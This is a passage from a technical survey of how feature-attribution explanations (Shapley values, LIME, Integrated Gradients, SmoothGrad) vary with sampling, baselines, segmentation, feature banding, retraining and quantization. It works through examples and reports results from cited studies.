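where the covariance matrix $T$ depends on the model and the input. They checked the result on a function of four features, raising the sample count fourfold at each step from 256 to 65,536 and repeating each estimate 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates followed the square-root curve closely, even at 256 samples. A user can also estimate $T$ from the samples of a single run, which gives error bars without any reruns.

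Choosing samples well sometimes helps more than taking more of them. Mayer and Wüthrich show that if no interaction involves more than two features, one random order of the features together with its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. The product $x_1 x_2$ is the simplest case, because two features have only two possible orders, and each is the reverse of the other.

How often the ranking changes depends on the gap between the scores as well as on the error. Suppose one feature's true lead over another equals the standard error of the difference between them, and the errors follow a bell curve. The two features then come out in the wrong order in 16 percent of runs, so the flip rate, the chance that two runs disagree on the order, is about 27 percent. Four times as many samples lower it to about 4 percent. If the lead is only a tenth of the standard error, the same extra samples lower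 the flip rate only from 49.7 to 48.7 percent. Because near-ties take so many samples to resolve, a lender would often do better to report them as ties.

Integrated Gradients has less trouble with numerical error, because the usual version involves no random draws. For a smooth model, the error of a midpoint sum with $n$ steps shrinks like $1/n^2$. In ReLU networks, the gradient jumps along the path, so the error shrinks roughly like $1/n$. If the scores don't add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as completeness requires, there are too few steps.

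### Two baselines and two opposite rankings

The product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ also shows what a definitional setting can do. Suppose the baseline for Integrated Gradients is $(1, 0)$. On the straight line from there to the input, $x_1 = 1 + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$, so the scores are

$$A_1 = (2-1)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad A_2 = (1-0)\int_0^1 (1+\alpha)\, d\alpha = 1.5$$

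From the baseline $(0, 0.5)$, the line has $x_1 = 2\alpha$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5\alpha$, and the scores are

$$A_1 = (2-0)\int_0^1 (0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\, d\alpha = 1.5, \qquad A_2 = (1-0.5)\int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The order has reversed. The model outputs zero at both baselines, so the scores add up to 2 in both cases. We solved the integrals exactly, so neither result contains numerical error.

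The ranking can also reverse between baselines much closer together than these two. With a baseline of $(\varepsilon, 0)$ the scores are $1 - \varepsilon/2$ and $1 + \varepsilon/2$, and with $(0, \varepsilon)$ they are $1 + \varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$. The features tie at a baseline of exactly zero, so even a tiny shift can put either one on top.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the baseline as a choice of what it means for a feature to be absent. Black is the usual choice for images, but a black pixel can itself be evidence, as with the black ball that gradient × input misses. The path from a black image also starts with inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the model's gradients are largely arbitrary.

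The choice of baseline also matters in real networks. Researchers often test a map by deletion and insertion. Deletion blanks out pixels from the highest score downwards and tracks how quickly the class probability falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the pixels back in the same order. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet18 network and 500 ImageNet photographs. DiffID was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

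The insertion and deletion tests have their own baseline, the value used for a blank pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, blanking pixels to zero makes gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion optimal on the deletion test, while blanking them with uniform noise makes other methods optimal. Part of the gap between 0.156 and 0.304 may therefore come from how well each baseline suits the test.

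No single baseline seems to work well for every model. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried a range of baselines on a variant of Integrated Gradients. Constant colours gave average results close to those of black on both networks tested. Uniform noise reduced the overlap between map and object by 31 percent on EVA-02, a vision transformer, but gave the best overlap of any baseline on ResNet101. A common response, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes, is to average the attribution over many baselines. The result then depends less on any one baseline, but the user still has to choose which baselines to include.

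For Shapley values, the corresponding choice is the reference population. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, give an example with independent features where the effect is easy to calculate:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 & \text{if } x_6 < 0 \\ a_3 x_3 + a_4 x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

For a person with $x_6 < 0$, the model ignores $x_3$. Yet the Shapley value of $x_3$ is $K a_3 (x_3 - \mathbb{E}[x_3])$, where $K$ is half the share of the reference population with $x_6 > 0$. In half of all feature orders, $x_3$ comes before $x_6$, so the calculation fills in $x_6$ from other people. Some of them have $x_6 > 0$, and the model then applies the formula that uses $x_3$. If a lender switches from a reference population where 10 percent have $x_6 > 0$ to one where 40 percent do, with the same average $x_3$, this person's Shapley value for $x_3$ quadruples.

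### How wide a neighbourhood to fit

LIME's kernel width determines how large a neighbourhood the linear fit covers. In one dimension, a simple stand-in is to fit a line to $f(x) = x^3 - x$ around 0, using points spread uniformly from $-w$ to $w$. The least-squares slope is

$$\frac{\int_{-w}^{w} x\,(x^3 - x)\,dx}{\int_{-w}^{w} x^2\,dx} = \frac{2w^5/5 - 2w^3/3}{2w^3/3} = \frac{3w^2}{5} - 1$$

For a very small $w$, the slope is close to $-1$, the true derivative at 0. It reaches zero at $w = \sqrt{5/3} \approx 1.29$ and is positive beyond that. A window of 1.25 gives a slope of about $-0.06$ and a window of 1.35 gives about $+0.09$, so the feature changes from lowering the output to raising it. Both slopes are correct, because the function falls near zero and rises further out, and $w$ determines how much of each part the fit includes. Bell-shaped weights, which are closer to what LIME uses,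 have the same problem. If their standard deviation is $s$, the slope is $3s^2 - 1$, which changes sign at $s \approx 0.58$.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that in LIME itself, a coefficient can also change sign as the kernel width varies, and that such a coefficient can be large enough to appear among the top features. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset. The explanation changed drastically with the kernel width, and at a width of 0.1 all the coefficients were zero. A narrow window recovers the true slope in the cubic example, but LIME draws a limited number of samples, and probably too few of them were close enough to the explained point to carry any weight.

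*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths for this reason. If the kernel is wide enough, every sample gets equal weight, so the explanation stays stable when the width changes. But the fit then describes the model's average behaviour over a wide region, which may have little to do with the prediction the user asked about. Amoukou and Brunel consider the width especially hard to tune when there are many features.

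### What the SAM study found in 2020

Bansal and colleagues were the first to study systematically how much these choices matter for images. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two were versions of the same networks that had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its prediction when an image contains a small amount of noise designed to change it.

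A reference map was made for each photograph and compared with a new map made after changing one setting. The maps were compared using SSIM, Spearman correlation and the correlation between their edge patterns. The methods included Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest area that, when blurred, brings the class probability close to zero. The table gives the average SSIM, with GoogLeNet first and ResNet-50 second.

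| Setting changed | Values compared | Ordinary models | Adversarially trained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, seed | 0 with 1 to 4 | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.71, 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, seed | 0 with 1 to 4 | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.96, 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad, sample count | 50 with 100 to 800 | 0.64, 0.79 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| Occlusion, patch width in pixels | 29 with 5 to 53 | 0.62, 0.82 | 0.65, 0.69 |
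| Occlusion, patch width in pixels | 53 with 52 and 54 | 0.92, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99 |

They also varied SmoothGrad's noise level, LIME's sample count and number of superpixels, and the blur radius and number of optimisation steps in Meaningful Perturbation.

Bansal and colleagues count all of this as sensitivity, but the rows have different causes. LIME's low scores in the first row come from using too few samples, and more samples would raise them. Changing the patch width changes what occlusion measures, from whether the model needs a particular spot to whether it needs a larger region. In one demonstration, Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a blank background and ran occlusion with patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 19 pixels across, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels across, patches of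 up to 29 pixels gave an empty map, because hiding a small part of the ball hardly affected the prediction.

The step count in Meaningful Perturbation doesn't always behave like an approximation setting. The search has no single best solution, so extra steps don't guarantee a better map. On one photograph of a couch, the ordinary ResNet-50's map was steady at step 209, noisy at 289, steady again at 379 and noisy again at 449. With the adversarially trained network, the search converged in about ten steps.

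The smallest change in the study, one pixel of patch width, barely altered the maps (last row of the table). But when each map was used to locate the object, the error on a single image varied with a standard deviation of 0.09 for GoogLeNet and 0.12 for ResNet-50. Those are about a quarter of the average errors, 0.35 and 0.46, although the study's text gives the figure as roughly 10 percent of the mean. Nearly identical maps can perform so differently probably because locating an object requires a cut-off between high and low scores, and a slight change in the scores can push many pixels across it.

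Papers that propose explanation methods usually report average accuracy over a dataset, which hides how much individual maps change with the random seed. A new seed improves some maps and worsens others, and these changes nearly cancel across the study's 1,735 images. Bansal and colleagues found that changing LIME's number of superpixels moved the insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing its seed did, but they calculated this ratio from dataset averages. If the seed's effects on different images are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{1735}$, or about 42, while a change in the number of superpixels can shift many images in the same direction. For a single image, the ratio could therefore be as low as 3. The number of superpixels still matters more, but the seed is also a concern for anyone looking at one explanation.

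Adversarially trained models had steadier explanations on most tests, and the accuracy scores of their maps varied 2.4 times less on average. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the models' gradients, which change much less when noise is added to the image. The advantage was smaller and less consistent for methods that hide whole regions, since the training covered pixel noise but not missing patches. With large changes in patch width, ResNet-50's maps were less similar after adversarial training (0.69 against 0.82). The training also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76 to 56 percent, so few people would adopt it just for steadier maps. The study also found that smoothing makes the maps of different models look alike, so stability alone is not enough to judge a setting.

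Sensitivity to settings has since become a recognised way to evaluate explanation methods. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German research centre DFKI includes it, and describes how to use it to choose settings, by adjusting them until the explanations stop changing. This is sensible for a sample count, but riskier for a setting that defines what the explanation measures, because the values at which explanations stop changing may be no more correct than others. For example, LIME's explanations stop changing at very large kernel widths, where they are no longer local.

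### How to cut up a page

LIME and image versions of SHAP give one score to each segment of an image, so the segmentation determines which parts can receive their own score. By 2024 there were signs that segmentation matters more than the formula for the scores. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested many combinations of the components of methods that hide parts of an image. They found that the segmentation had a significant effect and the way of calculating the scores made little difference. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, found that LIME's map of a barley grain changed with the segmentation, and that settings from published papers didn't work on their images, which were unlike ordinary photographs.

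Scanned documents are even less like photographs. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scanned pages to recognise 16 kinds of document, then used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with text boxes from character-recognition software, regular grids, and combinations of boxes and grids. They varied the sample count from 100 to 8,000 and kept LIME's other settings the same. The second column below is the average Spearman correlation between reruns with the same segmentation.

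| Segmentation | Agreement between reruns | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

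Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segments should follow the structure of a document. Their accuracy results partly support this, since text boxes alone did best on both insertion and deletion. Agreement between reruns seems better explained by the number of segments. The 4×4 grid, which is drawn without regard to the text, had the highest agreement, while text boxes with a 30×10 grid did worse than SLIC. Agreement also fell as the number of segments grew. With hundreds of small segments, each one has only a slight effect on the prediction, so their scores lie close together and the same sampling error reorders more of them. The choice of segments is a definitional setting, but it can determine how many samples the method needs.

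The insertion scores are harder to compare. Treating the rest of the page as one extra region lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.18, possibly because when only the text boxes count as segments, everything outside them stays visible throughout the test and gives the model information before any text box is inserted.

Agreement between reruns also doesn't measure how much an explanation changes when the segmentation changes. A smaller test in the same study comes closer to measuring this. Many documents in this dataset contain identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier research had found that classifiers rely on them. LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so an engineer using SLIC would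 have missed the shortcut in those documents.

This is a striking result for a single setting, but the test somewhat favours text boxes. The researchers chose the 15 documents because the code ranked first with text boxes, and they don't report how often SLIC ranked a code highly when text boxes did not. Rerunning the classifier on those 15 pages with the codes hidden would have shown whether it depended on them.

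### Rounding a number before explaining it

Tabular data involves a similar choice. For example, age may be stored in years or in broad bands, usually for reasons unrelated to explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how much this affects SHAP and LIME. He trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and kept that model fixed. He then replaced each age in the model's input with the midpoint of its band, using 3, 5 or 10 bands of either equal width or equal numbers of people. He explained the predictions for the same 120 people under every version, running Kernel SHAP three times and LIME five times for each.

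Patel first measured how much the score for age moved when he changed only the seed, and used that as a noise floor, a control that most earlier studies lacked. With SHAP, banding moved the score by more than the floor in all six versions, from 2.4 times as much with ten equal-sized groups to 59 times as much with three bands of equal width. With LIME, the movement exceeded the floor in only two versions, both with three bands. LIME's score also moved in the other four, but two ordinary runs of LIME differed by about as much or more. A study without the control might have reported those movements as an effect of banding.

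SHAP's larger change is partly legitimate. Kernel SHAP builds its test inputs by combining some of a person's values with values from a background row, and banding the age before or after this step gives the same input. Patel uses this to prove that explaining the model with banded ages is exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person of the banded age, with the background ages banded too. With three equal-width bands, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29, so a 40-year-old gets the explanation for a 29-year-old, which should differ from the one for a 40-year-old. Because banding changes the input and the reference data together, the results don't isolate the effect of a SHAP setting.

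The predictions changed far less than the scores. Banding altered the predicted class for 0.8 to 5.8 percent of people and hardly affected the model's accuracy. But 45 to 94 percent of people kept their predicted class while their SHAP score for age changed by an amount larger than 95 percent of the differences between reruns. A team that checks only accuracy after changing its pipeline would miss these shifts in the scores.

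LIME's smaller response isn't clearly a strength. Its coefficient is a slope, so the intercept can absorb a uniform rise or fall in the output. LIME also fits a straight line to what is now a step function, which may smooth out the steps. It has a setting that automatically sorts numerical features into quartiles, which Patel had to switch off so that the ages in his control runs weren't already banded.

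The rankings were much steadier than the scores. The median Spearman correlation between the original and banded rankings was at least 0.979 for both methods in every version. For LIME it was at least 0.986, higher than the 0.944 between two runs that differed only in their seed. Patel used the same seed on both sides of each banding comparison, so the higher figure doesn't show that banding made LIME more stable. The median person also kept the same top three features in every version, but that guarantees an unchanged top three for only about half of the 120 people. Medians, like SAM's averages, can hide changes for individuals. With three equal-width bands, age itself moved by at least one place in the SHAP ranking for 80 percent of the people.

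## Changing the parameters of the model, by fine-tuning or retraining

When a lender updates its model, an applicant's attribution can change substantially even if their predicted probability of default hardly does. Shapley values with a fixed baseline are guaranteed to stay almost the same only if the two models also agree on some inputs that no real applicant would have, and gradients can change substantially even then.

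### A small ripple in the output

Suppose an update adds a very fine ripple to a model with one input:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + 0.01\sin(10000x)$$

The output changes by at most 0.01, but the derivative of the ripple is $100\cos(10000x)$, so the gradient can change by up to 100. It changes by exactly 100 at $x = 0$, where the two models return the same output.

A Shapley value with a fixed baseline moves by at most 0.02, however many features the model has. It averages the differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ with positive weights $w_S$ that add up to 1, and each $v$ is an output of the model, so the ripple moves each $v$ by at most 0.01. If $v'$ and $A'$ belong to the updated model, then

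$$|A_i' - A_i| \;\le\; \sum_S w_S \Big( \big|v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{i\})\big| + \big|v'(S) - v(S)\big| \Big) \;\le\; 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$$

Occlusion uses just one of these differences, so the same limit applies to it.

Integrated Gradients has no such protection once there are two features. With the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, adding the ripple $0.01\sin(10000(x_1 - x_2))$ to the model raises the first feature's score by 100 and lowers the second's by 100. The ripple is zero along the straight line between the two points, where $x_1 = x_2$, but its slope there is 100 in $x_1$ and −100 in $x_2$. The two changes cancel in the total, so the completeness check would not detect them. The two Shapley values each change by about 0.003.

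SmoothGrad is in between. If the output changes by at most 0.01 everywhere, the exact average of the gradient over noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes by at most about $0.008/\sigma$, which is 0.08 for $\sigma = 0.1$. But SmoothGrad averages a limited number of samples, and with 50 the one-dimensional ripple would still typically change the score by about 10.

Ordinary training would not produce this particular ripple, which needs a weight of 10,000. But many networks use ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The output of such a network consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges, and an update can change the slopes of these pieces while barely changing the output values.

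### From a shift in the data to a shift in the gradient

In a smooth network, a small change in the model parameters limits how much the gradient can change. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, used this to bound how much gradients change when a lender trains a model on a dataset $D_1$ and then fine-tunes it on a slightly different dataset $D_2$. They first bound the change in the parameters in terms of the change in the data, then bound the change in the gradient in terms of the change in the parameters.

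The first step gives

$$\lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{L \, d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}} + C$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters before and after fine-tuning. To get the distance $d$, we pair each row of the old dataset with a row of the new one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. $L$ is the fastest rate at which the old model's loss can change as an input moves. The constant $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a common penalty that adds $\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the training loss and so discourages large weights.

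The proof starts by bounding the loss of the old parameters, which rises by at most $Ld$ when the data move by $d$. Around the new minimum, the loss curves upwards at least as steeply as the weight-decay term, so at distance $r$ it is at least $\gamma r^2$ above the minimum. The old parameters are therefore at most $\sqrt{Ld/\gamma}$ from the new minimum. The constant $C$ accounts for one dataset being harder to fit than the other, and Meyer and colleagues expect it to be small.

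The second step is

$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert \nabla_x f(x;\theta_2) - \nabla_x f(x;\theta_1) \rVert_2 \;\le\; K \, \lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert_2$$

Here $K$ measures how strongly the gradient reacts to the parameters, averaged over inputs and over the straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. For a network with one hidden layer, they show that

$$K \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\lVert\theta\rVert_2 + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j,k} \big(W_2^{k}\, W_1^{j,k}\big)^2}$$

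where $W_1^{j,k}$ is the weight from input $j$ to hidden unit $k$, $W_2^k$ is the weight from that unit to the output, and $\beta$ is the greatest curvature of the activation function.

Weight decay helps in both steps. It makes the loss steeper around its minimum, which keeps the two sets of parameters close together, and it keeps the weights small, which lowers $K$. It would also rule out the ripple, because with $\gamma = 0.001$ a single weight of 10,000 adds 100,000 to the loss. Curvature matters only in the second step. A ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so a tiny change in the parameters can push an input across the corner and change the slope abruptly. Softplus rounds off this corner, and a smaller $\beta$ makes it rounder.

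Deep networks violate most of the assumptions. The first step requires a loss that is quadratic near its minimum and training that reaches a single minimum for each dataset. The second requires one hidden layer, independent and normally distributed inputs, and a smooth activation function. For a ReLU, $\beta$ is infinite, so the bound gives no limit. The theory also can't account for the effect of the training seed. If the data stay the same, $d$ and $C$ are zero and the parameters should not change, but retraining from another random start would change them. Meyer and colleagues offer the bounds as a guide to which training choices should help, not as numerical estimates.

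The researchers tested the predictions on three tabular datasets using networks with five layers of 50 units. The WHO data have 2,928 rows and 18 features, and the task is to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. HELOC contains 9,871 credit applications with 23 features, and Adult lists six features and an income class for each of 32,561 people. For the WHO data, the researchers trained the first model only on the years before 2012 and the second on every year. For the other two datasets, they created the shift by adding random noise to the training inputs.

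Fine-tuning changed the parameters much less than retraining did, but it changed the gradients only somewhat less. On the WHO data, with ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001, the parameters moved by 1.53 after fine-tuning and by 3.50 after retraining from scratch. The gradients changed by an average of 0.122 and 0.150 respectively, and the ranges of the middle half of the trials overlapped. Retraining started from the same random weights as the original model, so a new seed might well have widened the gap. The comparison is also imperfect because the models for fine-tuning first trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) and the others for only 80. Meyer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where possible, which is reasonable, but a lender shouldn't expect it to preserve explanations nearly as well as it preserves weights.

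Training choices that get less attention also affected stability. On HELOC, lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer epochs kept the gradients closer to those of the original model. Among tree models, random forests had steadier attributions than single trees, but limiting tree depth didn't always make attributions steadier.

### Does weight decay steady the gradients or shrink them?

The table gives the results for retraining on the WHO data, including sign agreement on the top features.

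| Activation function | Weight decay | Change in gradient (L2) | Sign agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0 | 0.295 | 0.63 |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.64 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.73 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.72 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 5$ | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.77 |

Heavy weight decay cut the change in the gradient, measured by L2 distance, by 99 percent. This figure may overstate the gain in stability, because L2 distance also falls when all the scores shrink, which leaves the ranking of the features unchanged.

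Most of the improvement from weight decay seems to come from the gradients becoming smaller. The L2 change fell by 99 percent, but the disagreement on the top features fell only from 37 to 27 percent. Raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 only about halved the distance between the parameters (from 3.50 to 1.79), yet it made the change in the gradient fifty times smaller. The softplus network with $\beta = 5$ had a change 25 times as large as the heavily decayed network's and still agreed better on its top features. Weight decay does steady the gradients somewhat, and the drop in disagreement is worth having. Dividing the change by the length of the gradient would give a fairer measure of how much it steadies them.

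The same problem affects some newer measures. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that attributions should hardly change when a model's parameters hardly change. They score reliability as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between attributions. One version of the score compares successive checkpoints or retraining seeds. With L2 distance on the WHO gradients, the score would rise from 0.77 without weight decay to 0.997 with heavy weight decay, and a developer could get most of that increase just by scaling down the output. A rank-based distance would avoid this.

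Stability also differed widely between explanation methods. On HELOC, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the training data, sign agreement on the top five features was 0.55 for gradients, 0.66 for LIME, 0.70 for Kernel SHAP and 0.94 for SmoothGrad. Two models gave an applicant the same five features with the same signs in 1 percent of cases with gradients, 7 percent with LIME, 9 percent with Kernel SHAP and 90 percent with SmoothGrad. A notice with five reasons would therefore almost always have changed after retraining, unless the lender used SmoothGrad.

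SmoothGrad had the highest agreement, which fits the calculation for the ripple, since averaging removes fine detail in the slope. The low agreement for LIME and Kernel SHAP is partly due to their own sampling, and Meyer and colleagues attribute LIME's mostly to its sample count. Agreement was much higher on Adult, at 0.84 or more for every method. But Adult has only six features, so any two lists of five share at least four, and agreement can fall below 0.8 only if some signs differ.

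### Why behaviour away from the data matters

The argument that limited the Shapley value to a change of 0.02 works for removal-based methods in general. Lin and colleagues prove that for Shapley values and occlusion,

$$\lVert A(f,x,H) - A(f',x,H) \rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\; \max_z |f(z) - f'(z)|$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Each score moves by at most twice the largest difference between the models, and the factor $\sqrt{d}$ comes from combining $d$ scores into one distance. For a change in output of 0.01 and 23 features, the whole attribution moves by at most 0.096. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative, since they cover the worst case.

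The difficulty is that the maximum is taken over every input $z$, including ones that cannot occur in practice. Suppose an update adds 1 to the score of anyone under 25 with a credit history longer than 20 years. No such person exists, so the old and new models agree on every real applicant. But to explain the score of a 22-year-old with a one-year history, the method may compare her with a 50-year-old reference applicant who has a 25-year history. This can involve scoring a 22-year-old with a 25-year history. Averaged over the two orders in which age and credit history can be replaced, the Shapley value for age rises by ½ and the one for credit history falls by ½, although no real applicant's score has changed.

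Training does little to constrain a model's predictions on the mixtures that the explanation method creates, because these inputs never appear in the data. Two retrained models can therefore make very similar predictions for real applicants but very different ones for the mixtures. For the same reason, someone can deliberately alter a model so that its explanations change while its predictions on real data stay the same.

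The bound also covers cases where only some of the filled-in inputs are unrealistic. If two models' probabilities differ by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs, and 10 percent of the inputs used to compute $v(S)$ are unrealistic, then $v(S)$ can change by up to $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.109$, of which 0.1 comes from the unrealistic inputs.

Conditional removal avoids the problem in principle. It fills in a missing feature from its distribution given the features that remain, so a 22-year-old gets the credit history of another 22-year-old. The maximum then covers only realistic inputs. In an experiment with logistic regression on synthetic data, Lin and colleagues confirmed that when two models were close on realistic inputs, conditional removal gave more stable attributions than using a baseline or using marginal removal, which fills in values from the feature's overall distribution.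 But the theorem assumes that the conditional distributions are known exactly, and they are hard to estimate. Conditional removal can also make attributions more sensitive to changes in the input.

Lin and colleagues infer that attributions should stay similar under accurate quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it can run on small devices. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) tested this on five image classifiers fine-tuned to tell pizza from steak or motorbikes from bicycles. They rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits and correlated the explanation maps with those of the original models.

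| Network | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.982 | 0.958 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.878 | 0.715 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.811 | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.670 | 0.593 |

LIME's attributions for EfficientNet-B0 changed greatly even though accuracy fell only slightly. This is consistent with the theory, because accuracy measures only whether the predicted class is right. On one photograph, rounding to 8 bits lowered EfficientNet's confidence from 0.924 to 0.539, and the bound allows a large change in the attribution when the output changes that much. Some of the change in LIME's attributions may also come from its random sampling, and rerunning LIME on the original network would show how much. Grad-CAM involves no sampling,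 so its lower correlation on EfficientNet must come from the new weights.

The maps for the rounded models were about as faithful as those for the full-precision model. For LIME on EfficientNet, the gap between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.156 before rounding, 0.179 at 8 bits and 0.141 at 4 bits. A developer who checks explanations on the full-precision model and then ships a rounded one may therefore be relying on maps that were adequate for the original but provide little information about the shipped model.

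### The same labels with unrelated gradients

Close outputs don't limit how much two models' gradients can differ, and neither do matching labels. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves the latter for classifiers with two classes. For any such classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that assigns the same label to every input, but whose gradient equals that of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary.

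We add a constant to $g$ where the first classifier's label is positive and subtract one where it is negative, choosing each constant large enough to give $g$ the same sign as the label. Constants don't affect gradients. The two pieces have different values at the boundary, so within the strip we scale them down until they meet at zero.

For example, suppose a lender approves applicants whose standardised income $x$, between −1 and 1, is above zero. The score $h(x) = x$ does this and has a gradient of 1. Now let $g(x) = -x$. Outside a strip around the boundary at zero, the second classifier's score is $g(x) + 1.1 = 1.1 - x$ for positive $x$ and $g(x) - 1.1 = -1.1 - x$ for negative $x$. It approves exactly the same people, but its gradient outside the strip is −1, which implies that a higher income counts against every applicant there.

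These two models assign the same labels but different scores. The first is more confident about an applicant with a high income, and the second is less confident. Most training methods penalise errors in the predicted probability as well as in the label, so training would normally favour whichever model has the lower loss. Black and colleagues suggest that models with identical labels are likely to have similar losses, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. The ripple is more worrying because it hardly changes the probabilities either.

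To find out how much real gradients vary, they trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets. In one set of models they changed only the random seed, and in another they removed only one row of the training data. They compared the five features with the largest gradients across models and, as a reference, across different inputs to the same model. The table gives the average top-5 agreement.

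| Dataset | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training row removed | Different inputs, same model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes) | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Colon tissue (images) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

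On German Credit, two models that differed only in their seed shared little more than one of an applicant's top five features, hardly more than two randomly chosen applicants shared within one model (0.27 against 0.20). An applicant's list therefore depended mostly on the seed. Removing one person from the training data also replaced about half of the top five.

German Credit is an extreme case. The networks had three hidden layers and 61 inputs after the researchers split each category into its own column, but only about 700 applicants to learn from. Many quite different functions fit so little data about equally well. The comparison apparently also includes pairs of models that gave the applicant different labels, so some of the attributions ought to differ. For 57 percent of the test applicants, at least two of 24 models disagreed on the label. The top features were much steadier on the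 larger Taiwanese and Adult datasets, though agreement of about 0.8 still means that one of the top five usually changes.

Using different test data for each model can also make the effect of a seed look larger than it is. In an experiment by Caraker and colleagues, 37 percent of feature pairs had an unstable SHAP order when each of the 50 models had its own test set. The figure was 23 percent when all the models shared the same training data and a single fixed test set.

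Coarser explanations may change less under retraining. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes, with four training seeds for each type of network. The gradients of two seeds ranked the same stop as most important only about half the time, because many stops had similar scores. They agreed more often on the most important family of features, in 95 to 99 percent of cases for the steadiest type of network and about 63 percent for the least steady. Similarly, a lender that retrains its model might find that "repayment history" remains the most important group even though the order of the variables within it changes.

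### Fine-tuned language models

Because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, one might expect a language model's attributions to settle quickly. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on two text-classification tasks for five epochs. After each epoch, he computed gradient × input for the same 500 texts and measured drift as one minus the Spearman correlation with the previous epoch's attributions. Drift dropped early, and he reports that attributions stabilized at epoch 3 in every run.

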